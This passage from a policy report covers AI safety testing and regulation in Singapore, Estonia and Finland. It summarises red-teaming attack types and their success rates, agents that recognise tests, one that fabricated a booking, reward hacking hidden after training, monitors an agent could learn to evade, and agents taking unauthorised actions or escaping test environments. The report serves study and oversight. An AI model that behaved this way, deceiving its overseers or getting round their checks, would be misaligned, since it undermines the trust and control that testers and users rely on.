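Safety scores can also mislead, because an agent can't leak data in an email it never sends. The institutes therefore excluded safety requirements that an agent never got far enough to meet or break. This exclusion mattered more in an earlier version of the test, which had 11 tasks and a different set of models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that South Korea couldn't apply 82% of the safety requirements to the weakest model there.

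The earlier version of the test also showed how much a result can depend on the tester. The best model met every requirement in 39% of Singapore's runs but 8% of South Korea's, and the institutes attributed the difference to how each had set up the exercise. The results were closer in the later test, though Model B still did noticeably better in Singapore. If only one institute had run the test, nobody would have known how much its software affected the score.

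The institutes also had people check a tenth of the later runs. These reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 99.3% of the requirements in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in South Korea's. In the earlier version, people and the grader had disagreed on about 18% of the safety requirements. The institutes credit detailed yes-or-no questions for making automatic grading reliable, but still recommend human checks where a judgment is subtle or the stakes are high.

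A small institute can run this kind of test. Even the slowest combination of model and task averaged about 13 minutes per run, so running all 720 one after another at that pace would take less than a week. Writing realistic tasks and grading rules takes much more work. Results from only 12 tasks are weak evidence of performance on other jobs, however often the institutes repeat each task.

### The 14-country red-teaming challenge

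In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought more than 80 experts to Singapore to attack AI applications and find their weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They came from partner institutes in 14 countries, namely China, India, Japan, South Korea and every Southeast Asian country except Timor-Leste. A similar challenge in 2024 looked for harmful stereotypes in four models, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*.

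This time the experts had three hours to extract secret text from seven simulated applications in English and from the same seven in a language of their region. The applications ran on two open models with 27 billion parameters each, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Gemma that AI Singapore, a national research programme, had adapted for Southeast Asia. Neither is a frontier model. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) groups the attacks into four types and gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

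| Type of attack | English | Regional languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Using gaps in how well the model understands a language | 48% | 59% |
| Using unusual forms of words or text | 22% | 53% |
| Using social or cultural cues | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as an ordinary task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that safeguards designed in English don't protect people well enough in other languages. The figures support this for two types of attack, but not for disguised tasks, where there was almost no difference between English and other languages, or for attacks based on social or cultural cues, which worked better in English.

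The percentages are hard to interpret because the challenge was also a competition. Participants chose their own attacks, and the fastest earned the most points. They may have used their best ideas in one language and quick guesses in another. The report doesn't give the number of attempts behind each percentage, so readers can't calculate an interval like the one in the Estonian example.

One Cambodian participant obtained a secret on the first attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts with the same question in English. The quick success in Khmer could be luck, because the report also describes a Khmer question that failed against one secret and worked, unchanged, against another.

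Some of the applications were also deliberately made easy to attack. The instructions for one said that security was not a concern and that the model could trust the user completely. When that application revealed its secret, the result showed the danger of careless instructions more than a weakness in the model's safety training.

The challenge was probably more useful for finding kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are. Vietnamese participants solved their easy tasks within half an hour but had less success using Vietnamese prompts on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean participants found that everyday Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. A developer that tests only translated English prompts would miss this. IMDA recommends repeating each test several times and involving native speakers.

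The exercise also included Concordia AI, an organisation from China, which is not a member of the international network. Representatives of the network attended as observers. Singapore could therefore bring Chinese and American-allied testers together on a practical problem without asking them to agree on rules for frontier models.

### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

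Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In the third joint test, one agent agreed to create a false identity and apply for an American social security number, apparently because it considered the task a simulation, and added a warning to use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases of such awareness for Model A in English and five for Model B. They can't tell whether the same agents would have refused a real request.

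Crude test data often revealed to AI agents that they were being tested. Earlier tests used email addresses such as bob@example.com and websites that visibly ran on the tester's own computer. For their joint test, Singapore and South Korea used more plausible names and addresses, disguised the locally run websites and copied the behaviour of widely used office tools. In that test, agents openly mentioned being tested in only one task, booking a flight. When the booking site wouldn't open, one agent decided that it was in a "demo/test environment" and invented a reservation.

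The institutes could count only the cases in which an agent stated that it suspected a test. An agent might recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count doesn't prove that the other agents believed the situation was real.

Governments that use agents can also compare test results with records of real work. This could reveal failures that the tests missed, such as an agent that protects personal data in every test but copies too much of it into real case files. Estonia and Singapore have the digital services to make such comparisons, but they would need strict limits on who could read the records, which contain the data that the agent is supposed to protect.

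More realistic tests are also riskier to run. South Korea's part of the joint test used a live Slack workspace, where an agent's mistakes could reach real people. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real systems and people across ten test runs. If an institute with over 100 technical staff can have such accidents, a smaller one should be careful about giving a powerful agent internet access.

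### What a small institute can contribute

Singapore's clearest contribution is testing how AI works in places and languages that large developers know less well. The British institute can test before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it has less reason to study how a shop assistant in Kuala Lumpur would phrase a request in Malay. Singapore can find people who know this, as the red-teaming challenge showed. Some gaps remain, however, as the third joint test did not include Malay, Tamil, Estonian or Finnish.

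Public services would be an obvious next subject. The Singapore–Korea tasks were mostly about companies, but the same method could test an agent in an Estonian benefits office. If the agent needed an applicant's address from the population register, the test would check whether it also read the applicant's family records or copied the personal code into an email. Estonia wouldn't need frontier compute for this, and its officials know which records an agent shouldn't access.

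The results would still apply only to the model that Estonia could get. Without access before release, a small institute finds faults only after people have started using the model, and the developer may replace the model before the institute publishes. The Singapore–Korea results, published in January and June 2026, don't name the models, so a ministry can't use the results to decide which one to buy, and outsiders can't check whether a developer fixed the problems. Anonymity may make developers more willing to cooperate, and the participants in the joint test say they were mainly studying methods.

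An institute that can use only a model's public interface may also underestimate the model's abilities. The network's guide warns that a model may have abilities that don't appear under default settings. Finding them can take many attempts, skilled staff and sometimes versions of the model without its usual safeguards. The British institute is much better placed than Singapore's to do this work, at least on closed models.

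Singapore's institute could not stop a release even if it found a serious fault. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample have the power to act on their results. The institute does have a direct connection to a regulator, IMDA, which could turn a finding into guidance for local companies. But IMDA also describes itself as an economic developer, so it may be reluctant to criticise companies it wants to attract. Publishing the names of tested models, at least once developers have had time to fix the faults, would make any such reluctance easier to detect.

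## Regulatory experiments at home

A government can try out rules on its own agencies and companies without the foreign developer's cooperation it would need to test a foreign model. If a rule works, larger countries may copy it. Estonia is planning identity codes for AI agents, Singapore offers guidance and helps companies test their products, and Finland was early to give its regulators powers under the EU's AI Act.

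### From a trial to a rule that others copy

A regulatory experiment starts with a problem that existing law handles badly. The government tries a solution on a limited number of people for a limited time, measures what happens and publishes the results, including the disappointing ones. Parliament can then write the solution into law, and other governments can adopt it.

A valid trial needs a comparison, because officials have to know what would have happened without the new rule. They also need to choose the main measure before they see any results, so they can't pick one that improved by chance.

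Finland ran an unusually good trial of basic income in 2017 and 2018. Its social insurance agency, Kela, randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people and paid them €560 a month whether or not they found work. By law, no one could volunteer or decline, so the group wasn't skewed towards people who expected to do well. Kela compared their employment with that of about 173,000 others on the same benefits. In the main comparison period, the people on basic income worked about six days more than the others.

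Even this result is hard to interpret, because in January 2018 the government tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits, which affected the comparison group more. Finland didn't go on to introduce a basic income, but other countries could still learn from the figures.

Trials of AI agents can also miss the worst failures, because these may be rare. If agents file 300 applications without a serious mistake, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). In a service that handles 100,000 applications a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 serious mistakes. Estonia's small population lets it introduce a new service quickly, but also means it takes longer to collect enough cases to find a rare fault.

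### Estonia's code for AI agents

An accountant who files an Estonian company's taxes logs in as herself and uses the rights the company has given her. An AI agent doing the same job has no login or rights of its own, so the tax office sees only the person whose login it uses. In an announcement on June 17, 2026, the Estonian government proposed giving agents digital identities (*Prime Minister Michal*, 2026). An owner could then limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or making payments up to a set amount, instead of giving it access to everything the owner can do.

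In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, describes Estonia's plan for software as a modest extension of the way Estonians already act for each other online. Ilves rejects the suggestion in some foreign headlines that the plan would give software legal rights. An electronic mandate records who grants authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. The tax office alone offers at least 191 permissions. Software cannot currently be a party to a mandate because both parties need a code and software doesn't have one.

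In the design Ilves described in August, a person would get a second code in the same format as their personal code, probably starting with 9. A separate register would link the two. The second code would belong to the person and could serve many agents, so replacing an agent wouldn't require a new identity.

By October the draft was narrower, letting each individual register one agent and leaving out companies, which the government had originally meant to include. Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, also promised less than the prime minister had in June. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports her saying that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

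#### An application to cut down a tree

Suppose a resident of Tallinn wants an agent to apply for permission to cut down a tree in her garden. If Estonia builds the system as planned, the application could go like this:

1. She registers an agent code. The register links it to her, so the city can check on whose behalf the agent is acting.
2. She gives the agent a mandate to read her property record and fill in the form until the end of the month. She keeps the right to sign.
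3. The agent contacts the city's system, which checks whom it represents and what it may do.
4. The agent fetches the property record and prepares the form. The systems log each action and the mandate behind it.
5. She reads the form, signs it with her own PIN and submits it. She then cancels the mandate, and the city's system must refuse any further request under it.

A separate project covers the third step. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million programme, running from May 2026 to April 2028, on how public services should deal with agents. It treats access to information, permission to act, and a person's approval or signature as three separate things. An agent allowed to read the property record therefore needs separate permission to submit the form.

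Cancelling a mandate can stop the next request, but it can't recall a form the city has already accepted or personal data the agent has already sent to a company's servers abroad.

Residents also need to be able to see the logs. Estonia's data tracker shows people what state bodies did with their data, but agencies join it voluntarily and it covers only 22 databases. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the government approved a bill in November to extend it to about 300, including some that the police and the internal security service use. The minister for justice and digital affairs said the tracker had already exposed several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. It would need additions to show what a resident's own agent did.

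Suppose the agent enters the wrong location, the resident signs without noticing, and a contractor cuts down her neighbour's tree. The code identifies the resident, but it doesn't determine whether she, the company that sold the agent or the developer of the model should pay. The agent can't pay, because it isn't a legal person. The government said in June that it must be clear who is ultimately responsible, and the Reason Reserve project includes work on defining responsibilities. Until a law or a court divides the liability, a good log mainly gives the parties better evidence for their dispute.

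#### What exists so far

| Part of the system | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Personal codes, digital signatures and mandates between people | Law, and in daily use |
| Data tracker | In use, voluntary for agencies, 22 databases |
| Data tracker for about 300 databases | Bill approved by the government, needs parliament's approval |
| One agent code per individual | Bill approved by the government, needs parliament's approval |
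| Checks on agents by public services | Project under way until April 2028, with a test of one service planned |
| Codes for companies, or several agents per person | Possible later step |

The Estonian government approved the agent-code bill on November 12. The bill would amend the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). In June, a government spokesman had said that much work remained before Estonia could issue a first code (ABC Color, *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

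No ministry approved the draft bill by the October deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did. Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous. Supporters praised the bill as a bold step, while critics dismissed it as a PR stunt, according to the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

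Arne Ansper, development manager at Cybernetica, raised a serious technical objection, telling the public broadcaster ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. An agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign that is as strong as the ID card people use. Estonians' personal codes are not secret, and the system is safe because a thief who knows a code can't use it to impersonate someone without the card and PIN. If an agent's code had no equivalent key, any other program could use the code to impersonate that agent.

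A voluntary code also does not identify agents that keep using their owner's login. If this is easier than registering, many people will keep doing it, and the city will still be unable to tell the agent from its owner. The share of agent activity that carries a code would therefore be a better measure of success than the number of codes issued, although services would have to estimate how much activity is unregistered.

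Estonia may also be legislating too early. Parliament could create the code long before the Reason Reserve project has worked out how a service should check an agent's authority. But the limit of one agent per individual makes the first stage a kind of trial, and the government plans to assess it before going further. To learn much from it, the government could randomly assign volunteers to file either through an agent with a code or for themselves. It could count wrong applications and actions outside the mandate, measure time spent, and announce beforehand what failure rate would stop the expansion.

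### Singapore's framework and its paid-for lessons

In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which gives organisations guidance on controlling the agents they use. It includes no plan for a national register like Estonia's. The framework is voluntary and creates no new liability, but organisations remain answerable under existing law for what their agents do.

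The framework has four parts. An organisation should first decide whether a task suits an agent and restrict the data and tools the agent can access. It should name the people responsible and require their approval before risky or irreversible actions. It should test the agent, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. Finally, it should tell users what the agent can do and train them to supervise it.

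For the tree application, a Singaporean company following this advice would give the agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. It might let the agent draft the form but require a human to submit it. The framework also warns that people who approve too many requests stop reading them. Estonia's signature requirement has the same weakness, since a PIN proves that the resident signed the form but not that she checked it.

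IMDA plans to revise the framework and has asked companies for comments and case studies. That is sensible because the technology is changing quickly, but a company's voluntary account of its own success isn't a trial. IMDA would learn more if companies also reported the agents they had withdrawn.

#### The assurance pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025, tested finished products. It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI, including Changi General Hospital and the bank Standard Chartered, with 16 specialist testing firms.

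Their report, published that May, advised companies to choose tests for the risks of their own products, because a general safety score reveals little about whether a hospital's tool summarises a medical report correctly. Companies should also expect to create much of their test data, since suitable data rarely exist. As in the joint tests, people need to check any automatic grading.

The report also advised testers to check a product's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Suppose a hospital's software extracts findings from a medical report, looks up a guideline and recommends a date for the patient's next examination. If it extracts the wrong finding but still recommends the right date, a tester who checks only the date would pass the software, even though the same mistake could harm another patient.

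In July 2025 IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and extended it to AI agents and to risks such as leaked data and malicious instructions hidden in text. The programme mostly offers help with testing, whereas a regulatory sandbox is usually a supervised trial in which a regulator watches a product and may adapt how it applies the rules. Singapore has few binding AI rules that a company would need relief from.

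The pilot also fed into a starter kit for testing products built on language models. IMDA published a draft in May 2025 that covered invented answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and resistance to hostile prompts. The agency has since begun work on guidance for testing agents. Singapore moved from a trial to a published method within months, much faster than the standards committees.

The pilot could show that testing was possible and where it was difficult, but not that it made products safer, because there was no comparable group of untested products. To find that out, IMDA could have tested every product at the start, helped half the companies immediately and the rest six months later, and compared the two groups' failure rates just before the second group got help.

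### Finland's supervisors and the missing sandboxes

Finland has gone further than Singapore in giving regulators legal powers. Its Act on the Supervision of Certain AI Systems took effect on January 1, 2026, making Finland one of the first EU members with a working national system for enforcing the AI Act. The law divides the work among ten existing authorities. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, coordinates them and is the contact point for the public and the European Commission.

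Using existing regulators makes sense in a country of Finland's size. The medicines agency already knows medical devices, and the financial supervisor knows banks, so neither has to learn its sector from scratch. But each authority may end up with only one or two people who understand AI. A single agency could bring those people together, but it would have to learn each sector.

An authority can fine a company up to €100,000 itself, while a separate sanctions board decides on larger fines. The board protects companies from a single official's judgment and should keep penalties consistent across ten authorities. For now, the authorities mainly enforce bans on certain uses of AI and requirements to tell people when they are dealing with it, because the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules.

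#### What an AI Act sandbox offers

The AI Act requires every member state to set up, alone or with other members, at least one sandbox where companies can develop and test their own products under a regulator's supervision. The Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027. Finland's plan puts Traficom in charge of the Finnish sandbox. Estonia's Reason Reserve project isn't a substitute for a sandbox, because it is preparing public services for agents, not supervising companies' tests.

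A company and the regulator first agree on a plan. The regulator then advises the company, watches the tests and can stop them if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. At the end it writes a report, which the company can use as evidence that the product complies. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act for breaches during the trial, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

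Estonia's government is also considering a different kind of test site, *Merepesa*, where developers could try out drones in the air, on the water and under it in the Gulf of Finland. Its AI advisory board discussed the concept in June. Open-sea trials are currently slow and expensive to organise, partly because the conditions for using test areas are unclear. The proposal is about autonomous machines and permits, so Estonia would learn little from it about frontier models.

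Spain, which is too large to count as a small state, chose 12 high-risk systems for its AI sandbox in 2025 and published a set of compliance guides that December. Denmark's data protection and digital government agencies opened a sandbox in 2024, and the insurer Tryg was among the first participants.

In 2021, the welfare agency of Norway, another small country with mature digital services, took a proposal to the data protection regulator's sandbox. The agency, NAV, wanted software that would predict how long people would stay on sick leave, so that staff could decide whom to invite to a follow-up meeting. The regulator concluded that NAV could probably use such a tool to support its staff, but doubted that the law let NAV train it on the past records of many people.

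This result was useful even though it did not give NAV permission to go ahead. It showed that the problem lay in the training stage and which legal question parliament would have to settle. A regulator that judged its sandbox by the number of products launched would have counted this as a failure.

### Do sandboxes work?

The best evidence comes from finance. In 2016 Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, opened the first well-known sandbox for companies to test new financial products. Of the 146 companies that applied to the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch.

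That figure is weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because the FCA chose companies with promising products. Such selection can make a sandbox look effective even if it has no effect. Suppose 100 companies apply, 40 of them strong and 60 weak, and that strong companies succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 20%, whether or not they enter the sandbox.

| Group | Strong companies | Weak companies | Expected success rate |
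|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 24 | 6 | 52% |
| Rejected | 16 | 54 | 29% |

The accepted companies succeed almost twice as often as the others, entirely because of which companies the regulator chose. A minister could truthfully announce that figure, but it would not show that the sandbox helped. Self-selection adds to the problem, because a company that expects to fail a test has little reason to invite a regulator to watch.

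*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) compares early entrants to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox with later entrants, so both groups had passed the regulator's selection. Companies raised about 15% more capital in the two years after they entered, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that entry reassured investors and reduced the cost of dealing with regulation.

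The study is good evidence that a sandbox can help young companies raise money, though early applicants may have differed from late ones, for instance by being quicker to spot an opportunity. Investment also doesn't measure safety, which is a larger problem for AI policy. Investors may back a company because a regulator has looked at it, whether or not its customers are better protected.

Sandboxes spread before this evidence existed. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial technology sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions, and the study appeared only in November of that year. Governments had copied an attractive idea from a respected regulator. So other countries adopting Estonia's agent codes would be evidence of Estonia's influence, but it wouldn't prove that the codes work.

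Data protection sandboxes have produced useful case reports, such as Norway's, but these reports can't show what participants would have done without help. They are better at showing where the law is unclear than at measuring whether a product became safer. AI Act sandboxes are too new to have a long record of doing either.

A regulator with more qualified applicants than sandbox places could draw lots, then follow both the winners and the losers. Small countries would rarely have enough companies for a conclusive result. Suppose 30 companies get a place and 30 don't, and 50% of the first group later pass an independent safety test, compared with 30% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for that 20-point difference runs from about −4 to 44 points, so the sandbox may have had no effect.

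Finland and Estonia could include more companies by agreeing with other EU members to use the same test and the same lottery. With 300 companies in each group and the same pass rates, the interval would narrow to about 12 to 28 points. The Act already allows joint sandboxes, but regulators would have to tell some good applicants that they had lost the lottery, which agencies that also promote local business will dislike.

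### Frontier developers are mostly out of range

These experiments mainly affect deployers. An Estonian city can refuse an agent that lacks a mandate, and a Finnish regulator can examine a local company's hiring software. In Singapore's pilot, testers examined the product built around a model. If they found a fault, the deployer could add a filter, rewrite the model's instructions or switch to another model, and the developer might never hear about it.

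The line is less clear for agents, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents directly to the public as well as supplying models to others. If Estonia's services eventually refused agents that lacked a code, those companies would have to support the code, or their agents could no longer file Estonian applications. They could do without so small a market, but would be more likely to support a format that other countries also used.

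Even then, the developer would only be changing how its agent proves its authority, and the model behind it could remain just as likely to misread a form, deceive a user or help an attacker. Agent codes limit the damage from some of these faults and help investigators afterwards, but they don't make a frontier model safer to train or release.

Public test results might have more influence on how developers build their models. The Institute of the Estonian Language publishes a leaderboard that compares language models on their Estonian, their knowledge of Estonian culture and their resistance to propaganda. The institute has found that simpler, cheaper models often do worse in Estonian. A ministry can use the results when it chooses a model, and a developer can use them to find weaknesses, though Estonia can't make developers care about their scores.

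The EU is better placed than small states to bring frontier developers into a trial. The Omnibus provides for an EU-level sandbox under the AI Office. Finland or Estonia could suggest a test there drawn from its own public services, such as whether an agent stays within its mandate, and rely on the Commission's authority over the developer.

### Whether the results would hold elsewhere

Estonia's codes for agents depend on a shared personal identifier, which many countries lack. Estonian public registers, banks and pharmacies all identify a resident by the same personal code, which Ilves compares to an address. In Britain, the tax office and the health service use different numbers for the same person, so a code for that person's agent would have no common identifier to attach to.

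Finland would find the idea easiest to copy because it already has personal codes, X-Road and a national service that lets people and companies authorise others to act for them. Singapore also has a national digital identity and a system for company mandates. Countries without these foundations could still adopt the separation between reading, acting and signing in their existing login systems. The EU's digital identity wallet, an app for proving facts about oneself, might carry a mandate across borders. However, it works with credentials that a person presents, while Estonia's system relies on a code that many databases share.

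Trust also affects the results. Estonians may accept a register that links them to their agents because they are used to seeing who has read their records. In a country where people expect the police to misuse such a register, fewer would sign up, and those who did might be unusually confident in the state. Estonia's uptake would then be a poor predictor of uptake there. Adopting the software would not give a foreign government that trust. Even with Estonia's expanded tracker, people would learn about surveillance by the police or security service only after the proceedings had ended.

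A small administration can also correct mistakes in ways that a large one can't. If an Estonian agent sends the wrong form, the official who receives it may be able to call the person who runs the register. Germany, with 16 states and thousands of municipal systems, would need written procedures and spare staff to do the same. A low rate of unresolved errors in Tallinn might therefore be due more to these quick calls than to the agent's code.

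Technical failures found in one country's trial should be more relevant to other countries than its success rates. If an agent in an Estonian trial treats permission to read a record as permission to change it, the same model could make that mistake in Kenya or Canada, whatever people there think of their government. Estonia and Singapore would help other countries most by publishing the tasks, the permissions and the logs of failed attempts, with personal data removed, so that foreign agencies could run the same tests on their own systems before copying a rule.

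## The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research

Singapore has also tried to influence which problems AI safety researchers work on. In April 2025 and May 2026 it brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who produced two lists of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. China is outside the international network of testing institutes, so the meetings gave Chinese researchers a chance to discuss technical safety with staff from several of those institutes.

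### How a hundred people agreed on a text

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, organised the first meeting, a one-day event on April 26, 2025, with over 100 participants from 11 countries. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's website, the discussions built on questions from an earlier conference in 2023 and on the International AI Safety Report. Singapore's government probably paid for most of the event, but the published account of the process doesn't mention funding or explain how the organisers chose the participants.

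The American participants included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese participants came from universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than from the companies that compete with American developers. People from British, Japanese and South Korean testing institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part. No US federal official is on the list of contributors.

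A committee of eight prepared a draft for consultation. Three members were from American universities, two from Tsinghua, two from the Montreal institute Mila and one from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research plans, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British institute. Participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds. Two of the five writing coordinators were officials from IMDA. The report came out on May 8, twelve days after the meeting.

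The Singapore Consensus committed its contributors to very little. They spoke for themselves rather than their employers, so neither OpenAI nor Tsinghua promised to fund a project, share data or change a model. The report is meant to capture points of broad agreement, but it doesn't record what each person thought of each passage. It also leaves out AI policy, including whether governments should restrict frontier models.

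Even so, the timing made the agreement politically useful. In February 2025, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor on the drafting committee, told Euronews that the summit had left people with the wrong impression that there was no agreement about AI safety.

### Three research problems

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after development.

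It is hard to assess a model's risks when the developer and the tester don't trust each other. The developer worries that the tester will leak the model's weights, and the tester worries that the developer will learn the questions and train the model to answer them. The two could load the model and the questions into a locked computer that neither can inspect and that releases only the score. The computer would also need to prove which model it had run, because the developer could otherwise submit a safer one than it sells. Song and colleagues consider such systems possible, but engineers still have to build them and decide how much access each kind of test needs. Singapore's testing institute would benefit, because a developer would risk less by letting it test an unreleased model.

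Developers struggle to reward an AI system for what they want instead of what they can measure. If a developer rewards a programming model whenever its code passes automatic checks, the model can earn the reward by fixing a fault in the code or by finding a trick that passes the checks without fixing it. Song and colleagues describe a model that wrote "let's hack" before using such a trick. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, the model learned to disguise them. That left the developer worse off, because the model's written reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

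Controlling a finished system gets harder when it is more capable than whoever supervises it. A developer can have a weaker but more trusted model monitor everything a stronger one does and pass anything suspicious to a person. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. A person then has to review about 209 actions to catch nine of the ten harmful ones. This example applies only if the agent isn't trying to fool the monitor. If it learns what the monitor overlooks, it could do much more harm unnoticed. Song and colleagues want researchers to estimate how often such arrangements would succeed, including chains in which each model supervises a more capable one.

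### What changed in 2026

The second exchange took place on May 18 and 19, 2026, and the new report followed in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Chinese participation had grown. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese organisations, and the contributors included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. There was still no US federal official. Neither year's list includes an Estonian or Finnish institution, although the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn contributed in 2026 through the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI.

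That institute and Concordia AI, the Chinese organisation that also joined Singapore's red-teaming challenge, helped IMDA write the 2026 report and run its secretariat. The people who draft have more influence than those who comment, as in standards committees. Both reports reprint a diagram from an essay by Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders. The diagram shows why AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence is the hardest to control. Other researchers might have chosen a different starting point.

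| Subject | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | A short passage under control | A fourth research area |
| Models with downloadable weights | Part of a passage on robustness | A section of their own |
| Models that recognise a test | A brief mention | A major obstacle to reliable testing |
| AI that supervises other AI | Mainly a research idea | Already in use at developers, without proof that the supervisors are reliable |
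| Science of measurement | A section of its own | No separate section |
| Off-switches | A separate topic | Covered for agents as "interruptibility" |
| Keeping agents willing to accept correction or shutdown | A separate topic | No separate heading |

Societal resilience means preparing hospitals, software suppliers and other parts of society for AI failures and misuse that nobody prevented. Part of this new area is relabelled work, since the 2025 report already covered tracking AI-generated content, models and chips in its control area. But the emphasis has changed, largely because of models with downloadable weights. Bengio and colleagues put these 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Once such a model is public, its developer can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.

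The 2026 report gives more space to removing dangerous material before training. In one experiment it cites, researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data. The resulting model was over ten times better at resisting later attempts to teach it that knowledge than models given safeguards only after training. Researchers don't yet know which other abilities they could keep out of a model this way.

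One subject that no longer has its own heading is how to stop a competitor from copying a model by training another on its answers. American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this, so the topic would have been awkward with more of those companies taking part. The heading may equally have been removed to make room for newer problems.

Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them. This is a surprising conclusion for a list of research priorities, because developers in those cases lacked a reason to apply existing research. The report does not make policy recommendations.

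#### Ten principles for agents

A companion report, based partly on leading developers' accounts of their own practice, sets out ten principles for managing risks from AI agents. Before release, an agent should have only the access its task requires, a traceable identity and auditable records. Its developers and deployers should test it under realistic conditions, against attackers and alongside other agents. Once it is running, people should be able to monitor and interrupt it, understand what it is doing, and overrule it.

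Estonia's digital services prepare it well for the principles on access, identity and records. It has much less to offer on groups of agents that fail together, a problem that Bengio and colleagues count among the least mature. Because the principles draw on leading developers' current practice, they are probably most useful to a ministry or bank buying its first agent.

### What rivals can afford to share

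Both reports identify research that competitors could share with little harm to themselves, and compare this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. One good example is a filter that removes instructions for biological weapons from training data. If an American company gave one to a Chinese rival, the rival would have a safer model but hardly a better product, and the American company would also be safer. The same applies to a warning that a new model makes some crime much easier.

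Test methods are harder to share safely. A developer can safely tell others that a certain kind of model may be able to break into a bank's network, but it may not want to share the sequence of instructions and tools that brought the ability out. A rival could use them to get more from its own model, and a criminal could use them too. Song and colleagues therefore warn that ways of eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. A demanding set of hacking tasks can also be used to train models.

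Research on supervising powerful AI raises a similar difficulty. A method that lets a weak model supervise a strong one makes the strong one safer to use, but it may also encourage developers to build systems that people can no longer check themselves. Bengio and colleagues caution against calling such work safety research when it mainly helps developers build more capable models.

Singapore's ministers have made a political case for sharing along the same lines. On September 24, 2026, Tan Kiat How told a forum on business with China that countries could keep different rules and still agree on evaluation, safeguards, incident reporting and open channels of communication. The aim, he said, is that "competition does not become recklessness" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Evaluation is easier to agree on than safeguards, because countries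 can compare test methods without restricting any company, while requiring extra safeguards at a certain level of capability would delay some companies' products.

A month later, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what to report, then work out how to exchange the information securely. Wong wants to include near misses that existing reporting rules don't cover. For instance, if an agent broke out of its test environment, the report could describe which safeguard failed and how staff noticed, without including the code the agent used to escape.

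Wong also used the comparison with aviation, where airlines and manufacturers share much information voluntarily. But international rules also require governments to investigate serious aviation accidents. A crashed aircraft is difficult to hide, whereas a developer can keep an accident on its own servers secret for months. A voluntary pilot scheme would therefore collect mostly the incidents that companies don't mind discussing, unless users and governments reported the others.

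### Signs of influence

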